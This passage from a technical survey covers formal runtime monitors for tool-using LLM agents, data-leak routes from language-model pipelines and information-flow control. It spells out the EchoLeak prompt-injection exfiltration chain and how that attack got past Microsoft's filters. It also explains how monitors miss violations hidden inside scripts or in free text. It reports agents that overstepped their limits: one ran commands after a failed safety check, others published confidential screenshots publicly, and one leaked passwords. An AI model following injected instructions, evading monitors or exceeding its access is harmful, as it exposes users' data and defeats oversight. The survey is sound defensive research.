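Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. For each setting, they also wrote 17 attack tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. They report that AGENT-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages combine ordinary tasks and attacks, and the results for the two are quite different. In the table, the first figure is for the model alone and the second is for the model with AGENT-C.

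| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance, ordinary retail tasks | 93.0% → 100% | 91.9% → 100% |
| Conformance, ordinary airline tasks | 70.0% → 100% | 71.3% → 100% |
| Conformance, retail attacks | 23.5% → 100% | 70.6% → 100% |
| Conformance, airline attacks | 47.1% → 100% | 78.4% → 100% |
| Utility, retail | 76.5% → 80.5% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Utility, airline | 42.0% → 43.5% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

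Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. The increases in utility are smaller than those in conformance but more surprising, since a strict monitor might be expected to hinder the agent. They arise partly because a task completed by breaking a rule doesn't count, whereas an agent whose call is rejected can try again to complete the task within the rules.

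The comparison with two other safeguards, DynaGuard and AgentSpec, used only Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. AgentSpec is a language in which developers attach rules to events, so that a proposed action triggers a test and a response. On ordinary retail tasks with the largest Qwen3 model in the study, conformance was 38% and utility 26% without a safeguard; 77% and 10% with DynaGuard; 84% and 37% with AgentSpec; and 100% and 53% with AGENT-C. DynaGuard improved conformance but cut utility by more than half, and on the retail attacks its agent did harm more often than the unguarded one (20% against 14%). AgentSpec did slightly better than AGENT-C on one measure, the same model's utility on airline tasks.

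AgentSpec is deterministic, so its failures need a different explanation from DynaGuard's. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. It can therefore miss violations that depend on that state, even though it applies its rules consistently. However, Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and an expert in its rule language might have got better results.

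Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are 2025 models, and the newest models may break fewer rules unaided. If so, the benefit would be smaller, but the guarantee would still hold because it does not depend on the model. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which reports the most recent comparable result, tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Its system reached 100% conformance with every model, while no alternative exceeded 93%.

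### Other monitoring systems

Other systems differ from AGENT-C in what their rules can express and when they apply them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of a future violation, whereas the other systems in the table decide whether a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

| System | Rules | Moment of checking | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-C, by Kamath and colleagues | Before, after and always, with values from tools and databases | While the model writes a call | Ordinary tasks take 44% longer with the largest Qwen3 model |
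| ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues | Temporal logic over yes-or-no tests and counters | Before each call, or on a recorded trace | 0.16 milliseconds per call |
| VIGIL, by Li and colleagues | Six patterns that can link calls through a shared value | Before each call, with open duties at the end | 0.27 seconds, or 4.38 when a model first drafts the rules |
| ProbGuard, by Wang and colleagues | Unsafe states and a minimum probability of avoiding them | At each step, looking ahead | Under 50 milliseconds for a household agent |

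ContrAgent is fast because it does not reread the trace. It turns each rule into the equivalent of a finite automaton, whose limited number of states summarise what matters about the past. For "no refund before approval", the automaton only has to track whether approval has occurred. Each new call updates the state, which takes the same amount of computation however long the run becomes. ContrAgent also separates assumptions about the agent's surroundings from guarantees about its behaviour. If an approval service supplies invalid data, the report attributes the fault to the service, not the agent.

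Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, whose tasks require an agent to follow written procedures in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. An unguarded Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures permit but stopped only 32% of those they forbid. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised the share of forbidden tasks stopped to 94% but lowered the share of permitted tasks completed to 64%. When a second language model judged each call, 98% of forbidden tasks were stopped, but the agent finished only 24% of permitted ones. With ContrAgent, the agent completed 90% of permitted tasks, and 98% of forbidden ones were stopped. On a weaker version of Gemini, the prompted procedures stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software ContrAgent builds on, so an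 independent replication would be welcome.

VIGIL applies rules to "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. A skill's documentation often contains safety rules that nothing enforces. One Databricks skill, for example, tells the agent to stop if the company's command-line program is older than a given version. In a test run, the version check did not return the required result, but the agent ran the program's commands anyway. VIGIL expresses this requirement as a "before" rule. When a rule fails, VIGIL uses the solver's proof to identify the call that violated it.

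Li and colleagues collected 152 recorded runs and labelled 72 of them as violations by hand. VIGIL detected 69 of the 72 and raised false alarms on eight of the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec detected 34, with 12 false alarms. A strong language model that read each recorded run in full detected 48, with five false alarms. This test is harder than the one used for AGENT-C, because a person's reading of the documentation decides what counts as a violation, and a language model had to turn that documentation into rules. The test measures detection on recordings, so it does not show how well an agent works after VIGIL blocks one of its calls.

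ProbGuard addresses violations that can no longer be avoided by the time a rule fails. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They describe each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They then count how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In their data, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. The resulting probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses this model to calculate the chance that the robot will never reach the unsafe state, and steps in when that chance falls below a threshold.

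ProbGuard's results depend heavily on the threshold and the response. An unguarded household agent behaved unsafely in 41% of tasks and completed 59%. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90%, unsafe behaviour dropped to 3% and completion to 10%. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the prompt at the same threshold, unsafe behaviour was 14% and completion 48%. In a separate test on driving software that contains no language model, a 70% threshold gave warnings of some violations up to 39 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 16 seconds ahead.

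Wang and colleagues built each model from 30 runs. They calculate that a formal bound on the error would require 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household ones. The bound would also hold only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. ProbGuard is therefore best understood as an early warning that can accompany a hard rule, since it cannot guarantee that the next action is allowed.

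Soteria, a system developed by He and colleagues, also looks ahead, but it has the agent write a plan before calling any tool. A program verifier then checks every path through the plan. In one example, a plan to cancel an airline reservation looks up the booking, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The verifier rejects the plan because the policy also requires a check that the passenger has not already flown. Without a plan, a monitor would block the cancellation only when the agent attempted it, perhaps after the agent had taken other actions it could not undo. Soteria also includes a monitor because the agent may depart from its plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to decide how to continue. Soteria's task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. *MENTOR*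 (2026) describes a similar combination, in which a monitor built from procedural manuals blocks unsafe calls and advises the model what to do next.

### What 100% conformance covers

A conformance score of 100% means that the calls the monitor observed satisfied the rules as written. For AGENT-C, this score follows from the proof, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software works as designed and measure its effect on utility. An agent can also follow the rules and still fail its task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AGENT-C conformed on every airline task but failed more than half of them, and an agent that refused every request would never break a prohibition.

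The rule for order details could still allow a leak. Anyone who types an email address that belongs to an account passes its identity check. A former partner who knows Sofia's email address and order number would pass, and the trace would conform. Kamath and colleagues' refund rule has a similar gap. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule checks whether the refund goes to the original method or the payment identifier contains "gift_card", so a refund to a stranger's gift card would also conform unless the refund tool makes its own check.

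Some violations go undetected because no rule covers them. Xiao and colleagues replayed their SOPBench rules over 5,435 recorded runs that broke the procedures, and the rules detected 75.1% of them. When they corrected every mistake in how the monitor read the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, detection rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to violations that their rules did not cover.

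Translating prose into logic introduces other errors. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes. The language model that drafted the formal rule dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. A translated rule can also be too strict in less obvious ways. The shop's policy lets customers confirm their identity by email or by name and postcode, but the order-details rule on its own would reject customers who use their name and postcode.

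Researchers differ in how much of the rule-writing they leave to a model. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy, and a small Qwen3 agent scored exactly the same with them as with the handwritten ones. However, no customer in those tasks was looking for a loophole. Xiao and colleagues translate each drafted formula back into English for a person to review. The procedure used by He and colleagues is to go through the policy clause by clause and check that every enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. This seems the best of the three approaches for catching omissions, because a reviewer who sees only the drafted rules has no reminder of what is missing.

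A conformance score also treats all rules alike, so a minor violation lowers it as much as a refund to the wrong person. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts without breaking any rule. For Claude 3.7, the share was zero in all three fields. Nearly all of its otherwise successful runs had broken a rule against sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, a violation few customers would notice. Without that rule, the shares were 59%, 26% and 19%.

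A correct rule can only be checked against events recorded in the trace. Li and colleagues describe a skill whose policy requires an integrity check after the agent writes an archive and before it deletes the original file. The agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The trace recorded only the call to the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. The retailer would have the same problem if its email tool copied each message to an outside marketing service without recording it in the trace. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the agent smaller tools or by recording what happens inside the large ones. AGENT-C relies on a related assumption that no other process changes the database during a run. If an order's owner could change between the check and the lookup, the proof would no longer apply.

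Attackers can exploit rules that depend on the contents of the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that more expressive rules can distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones more finely, but then depend on text an attacker may have written. If the retailer allows emails to any address in the order record, someone who can add a note to the record can include an address in it, and the rule will allow emails to that address.

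Free text is the hardest case, because these systems check tool calls and barely check the meaning of a message. Xiao and colleagues replayed ContrAgent on recorded prompt-injection attacks. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something false in its reply. The leak of the gift recipient's address would also pass, because the customer has logged in and owns the order, the lookup follows the login, and the email goes to the customer's own address. A rule to block it would have to track the gift recipient's address from the order record into the text of the email, which is what information-flow control does.

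## How data leaks from language-model pipelines

The gift recipient's address left the retailer in an email. Data can also escape when software fetches a document, writes a log or sends a prompt to the company that runs the model. A check can stop a leak only if the data passes through it. The table lists seven ways data can leave a pipeline like the retailer's. "Attacker" here means someone who deliberately tries to obtain the data.

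| Route | Where an outside check could see the leak | Needs an attacker? | Within the deploying company's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model puts private context into an ordinary output | At the outgoing message, if software knows whose data it contains | No | Yes |
| Retrieval returns documents the user may not read | Between the search and the model's context | No | Yes |
| One user's data reaches another | At each read from a shared store, such as a cache | No | Yes, except for stores at the model provider |
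| Secrets land in logs, screenshots or public repositories | At the write or upload | No | Partly, since employees also have personal accounts |
| Injected text makes an agent send data out | At any request to an outside address | Yes | Yes, if the company controls the software around the model |
| The model provider or a reseller exposes prompts | Just before the prompt leaves the company | Sometimes | Only until the prompt leaves |
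| The model recites its training data | At the output, given a copy of the data to compare it with | No, though attackers can provoke it | Only for data the company itself trained on |

### Leaks in ordinary use

The gift recipient's address and the calendar agent's email about a medical appointment are examples of the simplest kind of leak, in which the pipeline gives the model more data than the task requires and relies on the model to leave out the rest. A check on the outgoing message can recognise some data by its form, such as card numbers, but it cannot recognise the gift recipient's address this way because it looks just like a customer's. The lookup tool proposed in the hazard analysis prevents this leak however the model words the email, because the tool leaves out the address.

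Many pipelines also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This leaks data if the search runs with the software's access rights instead of the user's. Suppose the retailer gives its staff an assistant that can search every file on the company's shared drive. A warehouse worker asks about holiday pay, and the search returns a passage from a manager's salary review. Ordinary code is unlikely to recognise the passage once the model has paraphrased it, but before the passage enters the context, the code can check whether the worker is on the list of people allowed to open the file. This check is deterministic, but it relies on the list being right, so it would pass a file that someone had shared with the whole company by mistake.

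Data can also leak from one user to another through ordinary software bugs outside the model. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Agents add more places where this can happen, such as a memory of past conversations or a cache of earlier answers. Engineers can label every stored item with its owner and have the software refuse any read on behalf of someone else. Without these labels, a monitor that follows a single conversation may miss the leak, because another user's data arrives as the result of a permitted call.

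### Screenshots, logs and public repositories

Coding agents have published confidential material while carrying out harmless requests. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number as 343.

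In the cases Glow investigated, a developer asked an agent to change a user interface and show reviewers screenshots of the result. GitHub lets people attach screenshots through a web browser, but the agents worked through text commands and had no equivalent. Many of them created a public repository, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private review. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the screenshots included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

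Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. The agent had to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. In its reasoning, it noted that GitHub would not display pictures from a private repository to the reviewers, and that the project was supposed to contain only one web page. It met both requirements by creating a public repository for the two screenshots. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent never mentions keeping the pictures private. In hazard-analysis terms, it had a goal and a restriction but lacked the relevant safety constraint.

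Software between the agent and GitHub could have caught this without interpreting the images, by refusing to create a public repository or to upload anything to an account the company does not own. Later checks work less well. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so an audit of the company's GitHub account would have missed them. Tools that scan repositories for secrets read only text.

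Glow sells security products, and its report counts the exposures it found without relating them to the number of tasks agents performed. Its figures therefore show that the problem is widespread, but not how often an agent's task leads to an exposure. The exposures also had more than one cause. Developers at around a third of the organisations used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Agents chose the tool at several large organisations, but people may have chosen it at others.

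Passwords and access keys can leak in a similar way. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that a coding assistant leaked live passwords after it could not find its configuration file and read all the environment variables on the computer, where programs often keep passwords.

Data also leaks, less visibly, into logs. The formal monitors require a trace of every tool call and result, and that trace contains a second copy of customers' orders and addresses. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intrusion at a company that runs models for others. The intruder retrieved the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents, and logs also exposed the access keys of two cloud customers. Software can remove keys and addresses before it writes a log, but this leaves a monitor with less information. For example, a rule that compares the recipient of an email with the owner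 of an order needs both values, or coded forms that can still be compared.

### EchoLeak: from an incoming email to an outside server

An attacker can use prompt injection to make a pipeline send out data that it would otherwise keep. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the reference CVE-2025-32711, is a well-documented case. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and it can read the emails and files that its user can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the account by Aim Labs, the security researchers who discovered it. The data moves in five steps:

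1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search adds the email to the model's context, alongside internal information.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image, with confidential details from the context in the image's web address.
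4. The employee's email or chat program displays the answer and automatically requests the image.
5. The request delivers the web address, and so the confidential details, to the outsider's server.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and sees at most what looks like a broken image. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links from answers, and its restriction on where images could come from.

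Aim Labs calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation". Text from outside the company and data from inside it entered a single context, and no software prevented the outside text from determining what happened to the inside data. Access permissions would not have prevented the leak, because Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to see and gave its answer to that employee. A monitor of tool calls could also have missed the leak, because Copilot had no tool for sending email and the data left when the display program requested an image.

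Reddy and Gujral recommend separating trusted from untrusted content in the prompt. One version puts markers around outside text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. This may reduce the number of successful attacks, but the model can still follow those instructions, so the markers don't enforce the separation. A stricter version keeps outside emails out of any context that contains internal documents. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. But an assistant restricted this way cannot compare a supplier's email with the contract on file, which is the kind of task people want it for.

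A less restrictive rule would apply at the fourth step. If the context contains an outsider's email, the display program could refuse to load any remote image in the answer. The employee would lose little, and the rule would not depend on recognising an attack. But it would block only one route for leaks, and engineers would need a similar rule for every other way an answer can trigger a request. Information-flow control generalises this idea by tracking which data could have influenced which.

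Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a path existed in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often attackers use one.

### Model providers and resellers

A business that doesn't run a model on its own computers sends every prompt to an inference provider, which runs models for other companies. The retailer's prompts would include customers' messages and order records. Some businesses use an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, and some providers forward requests again. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that every company that handles a request can see the whole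 prompt and response.

Many providers offer "zero data retention", meaning that they do not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them, but customers cannot normally verify this. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt by the security company Dragos to test such promises from outside. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and bait credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any use meant that someone had read the prompt, and the team could tell which one.

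KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos's team sent during a few short windows in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests as they arrived. If so, a zero-retention setting, which governs what the provider stores afterwards, could not have protected them. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried that setting.

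Other leaks in the study involved no break-in. On a marketplace where resellers compete on price, some sellers switched on logging and collected the prompts that passed through. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Fetching a link does not prove that a person read the prompt, since security software may do it automatically. But in one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team had sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so the rest must have come from a stored copy.

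OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautions, so the 125 endpoints did not necessarily all violate zero retention. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It said it had disabled the mechanism on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and had found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

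The Dragos study gives strong evidence for the leaks it detected, because each bait key existed in only one prompt. Its method probably undercounts leaks, since a thief who reads a prompt but doesn't use the key leaves no sign. The study also does not estimate what share of all providers leak.

Model providers can also expose their customers' data. Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing and stored them in a private repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's coding agents then published a credential for that repository on GitHub. An outsider used it to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples.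 This could have happened even if the customers' own safeguards had worked perfectly. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed conversations people had held with Notion AI. Providers may also expose prompts in the normal course of business. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

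The retailer cannot put a check inside any of these companies, so its last chance to remove data the model does not need is just before its software sends the prompt. For instance, the model can draft an email around a placeholder, and the email tool can fill in the customer's address afterwards, so the provider never receives it. This doesn't work for a complaint in which the customer describes an illness, because the model has to read the complaint to answer it.

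For that remaining data, the retailer has to choose whom to trust. It can avoid intermediaries by buying directly from the company that runs the model, and it can plant bait credentials to detect a theft after the fact. It can also run an open model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, but Dragos considers running a model locally worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Another option is special hardware protection at the provider, though the intruder at NEAR AI could have observed requests during processing even for customers using its confidential mode.

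### Recited training data

A language model can also reproduce passages from its training text. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered more than 600 such passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained people's names and contact details. An output check could compare each answer with the training text, but usually only the model's developer has that text. The comparison would also miss paraphrases.

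The retailer has more control if it trains a model further on its own customer conversations. It can compare the model's output with the original data, and it can remove names and addresses before training. Removing them matters more, because a database can limit who sees each customer's record, but anything a trained model has memorised is potentially available to everyone who can query it.

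## Tracking and restricting where data flows

A monitor that checks only tool calls treats an email to a logged-in customer the same way whether or not it contains a stranger's address. Information-flow control can distinguish the two cases because software labels data by secrecy and trust when it enters the pipeline, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before anything leaves. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976. Most researchers who have applied information-flow control to agents want to stop prompt injection, but the same labels can stop leaks that involve no attacker.

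### Labels and the join rule

A secrecy label records who may read a piece of data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. The simplest scheme labels data as public or secret and as trusted or untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer secrecy label that lists the authorised readers.

The labels form a lattice, a set ordered from less to more restrictive in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Data may move to a place with an equal or stricter label, but not to one with a looser label. A shorter list of readers is stricter, so the join of two lists is their intersection:

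{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose people A, B and C are allowed to read a sales report, and B, C and D are allowed to read a salary table. Text based on both could reveal something from either, so only B and C are allowed to read it, because only they can read both sources.

Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If each label lists the people who could have written the data, the join of two labels is the union of their lists, because any of those people could have influenced the result. A full label has a trust part and a secrecy part, and software joins each part separately.

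The rule covers the retailer's gift recipient. Suppose a customer shares an account with her partner, who sent a kettle to a friend. The customer and her partner may both read the item and its price, but only the partner and the friend may read the friend's address. The join of these labels contains only the partner. Software that applies the rule would therefore block any email to the customer containing text based on both the purchase details and the address.

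### Why a model's output inherits every label

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each calculation. If the code adds a price to a delivery charge, the tracker can leave the address's label off the total, because the total does not depend on the address. But a language model computes each word from its whole context, and no software can yet reliably determine which parts of the context mattered. Searching the output for copied text can miss leaks, because a summary can disclose a diagnosis without repeating a word of the medical record.

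Costa and colleagues therefore label everything a model writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read. The rule is needed for trust as well as secrecy, because an instruction hidden in one email could change any part of the answer, including the parts about other emails.

The rule prevents leaks, but it also stops the agent from answering customers. Once the retailer's model has read the full order record, everything it writes carries the label that allows only the partner to read it. The software would block an email to the customer even if it said only that the kettle had been dispatched.

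### FIDES and the email summary

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps restricted data away from the model that chooses actions. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and uses tools while a second, isolated model reads untrusted text.

In one of the paper's tasks, a user asks the agent to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. FIDES handles it as follows:

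1. The planning model calls the tool that reads emails. Software around the tool labels each field of the result. The body of each email is untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
2. Adding the bodies to the planning model's context would make the context untrusted. FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Fields that would not tighten the context's label stay visible.
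3. The planning model asks the isolated model to summarise the variable's contents. The isolated model has no tools. FIDES puts the summary in another variable, labelled with the join of everything that went into it.
4. The planning model calls the Slack tool, giving the recipient and the name of the summary variable. FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy. The planning model chose the call and the recipient without reading any untrusted text, so FIDES fills in the summary and sends the message.

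If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker, only the isolated model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. It can still write a false or empty summary, which the recipient will read. A policy could also require trusted message text, but then the agent could not send summaries of outsiders' emails.

Other tasks require the planning model to learn something from the hidden text. For example, the user may want a calendar entry if any of the emails contains a meeting request. The planning model can query the isolated model and restrict the answer to yes or no. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. Yes-or-no values carry the least, followed by choices from a fixed list and then free text. A policy can then let the planning model act on an untrusted yes or no, because one bit is too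 short to hold an instruction, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

FIDES can check two kinds of policy before a tool call, and developers can require either or both. The trust policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The secrecy policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is authorised to read it. If a tool requires only the trust policy, FIDES treats any release of secret data from a trusted context as intentional. It would allow the email with the friend's address, because no attacker was involved and the retailer's own records are trusted. To stop that leak, the retailer has to enforce the secrecy policy as well.

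FIDES leaves some routes open by design. It normally treats a reply to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, whereas in EchoLeak the data escaped through an image in the reply. Costa and colleagues say developers can check replies too. They also assume that no adversary can see the prompts, so the guarantee doesn't cover theft at the model provider.

### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

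Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. In words, the steps that the agent actually took would have had the same publicly visible effect if the secret data had been different. In symbols, let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if they agree on everything public. Starting from planner state σ and message m, the agent runs on d₁ and takes some sequence of steps. Let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

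if (σ, m, d₁) →*_g (σ′, m′, d₁′) and d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

A step that forwarded a secret record to a public page would break this condition, because a different record would leave a different page.

Non-interference is stronger. It compares two complete runs, one on d₁ and one on d₂, and lets the agent choose its steps afresh in each. If the runs end in states d₁′ and d₂′, it requires that

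if d₁ =_L d₂, then d₁′ =_L d₂′.

The calendar agent satisfies explicit secrecy but not non-interference. It reads the user's private appointments and moves a meeting with Bob only if there is a clash. Explicit secrecy holds because the notice to Bob contains only the new time, and the step "move the meeting to three o'clock" has the same effect whatever the calendar contains. But the agent violates non-interference, because Bob can infer from the move that the user has something else on at noon. With an empty calendar, the agent would have left the meeting alone.

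One such inference leaks little, but several can add up. Twenty visible yes-or-no choices can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit number. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. If the agent answers more slowly when it processes a long medical letter, someone waiting for the reply could learn that the letter exists.

Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too strict for agents. It would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after a tool had read something secret, so a private appointment could never lead the calendar agent to move a meeting. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the compromise, explicit secrecy, arguing that it is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a language model's context. The paper proves a form of non-interference for every agent written in its own small programming language. The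 theorem allows for the model's randomness but does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) provides some test evidence of how much this matters. In 40 of its scenarios, information flowed only through the agent's choice of action, and FIDES missed 23 of them. FIDES also reported a flow in 94 of 140 scenarios where there was none, which is expected from a rule that passes on every label. NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, missed three of the 40 and raised one false alarm in the 140. However, it was wrong in all 14 harmless scenarios with several sources or overlapping topics, while FIDES was wrong in nine.

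### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The benchmark injects instructions into the data that the agent reads. The table shows their 2025 results with GPT-4o. The attack count excludes cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The last column shows task completion without attacks, averaged over the four environments.

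| Planner | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, with or without FIDES's variables, but the variables made the checked agent more useful. With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, and 16 points more with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. With checks off, handling variables lowered FIDES's completion rate below the basic planner's, by 6.3 points when both used o1 and by 23.7 points when both used GPT-4o, which often muddled the variables' names. The 6.3-point figure therefore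 does not measure the full loss of usefulness from adding security. With GPT-4o, the unprotected basic planner completed 84% of tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 50%.

Many of the failures were correct refusals. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it. Reading the bill makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Labels can't be used to distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, and a person would also have to check before paying.

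The zero in the table depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels already covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to identify these places itself. The researchers also did not count attacks that only altered text, such as the wording of a summary, without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

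These figures are now old. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because current frontier models resist the benchmark's injected instructions without any defence. AgentDojo can still be used to measure how many tasks an agent fails because of a defence, but no longer how many attacks the defence stops.

### Labels that only tighten

Under the join rule, a label can only stay the same or become stricter as the agent reads more documents. Because the list of readers and trust levels is finite, the label soon settles at a point where the agent is allowed to do very little. Researchers call this label creep.

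Part of the problem comes from how engineers divide the work among agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls each, shared among several agents that remember everything they have received. They measured the share of calls that were tainted, meaning that they introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The share was lower when agents could message each other directly, because a message relayed through other agents taints them too. Splitting the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also lowered it. For the retailer, this suggests using a separate agent for order records. But in fully connected designs the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents, and even the best layout left many calls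 tainted. The simulation contained no language model, so it tests how labels spread but not how agents behave.

Another approach is to have a program estimate which inputs influenced a model's output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels on an agent running the small open model Qwen3-8B, but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. That may be a good tradeoff for a company that would otherwise use no labels, but the check is no longer deterministic and will sometimes let a secret through.

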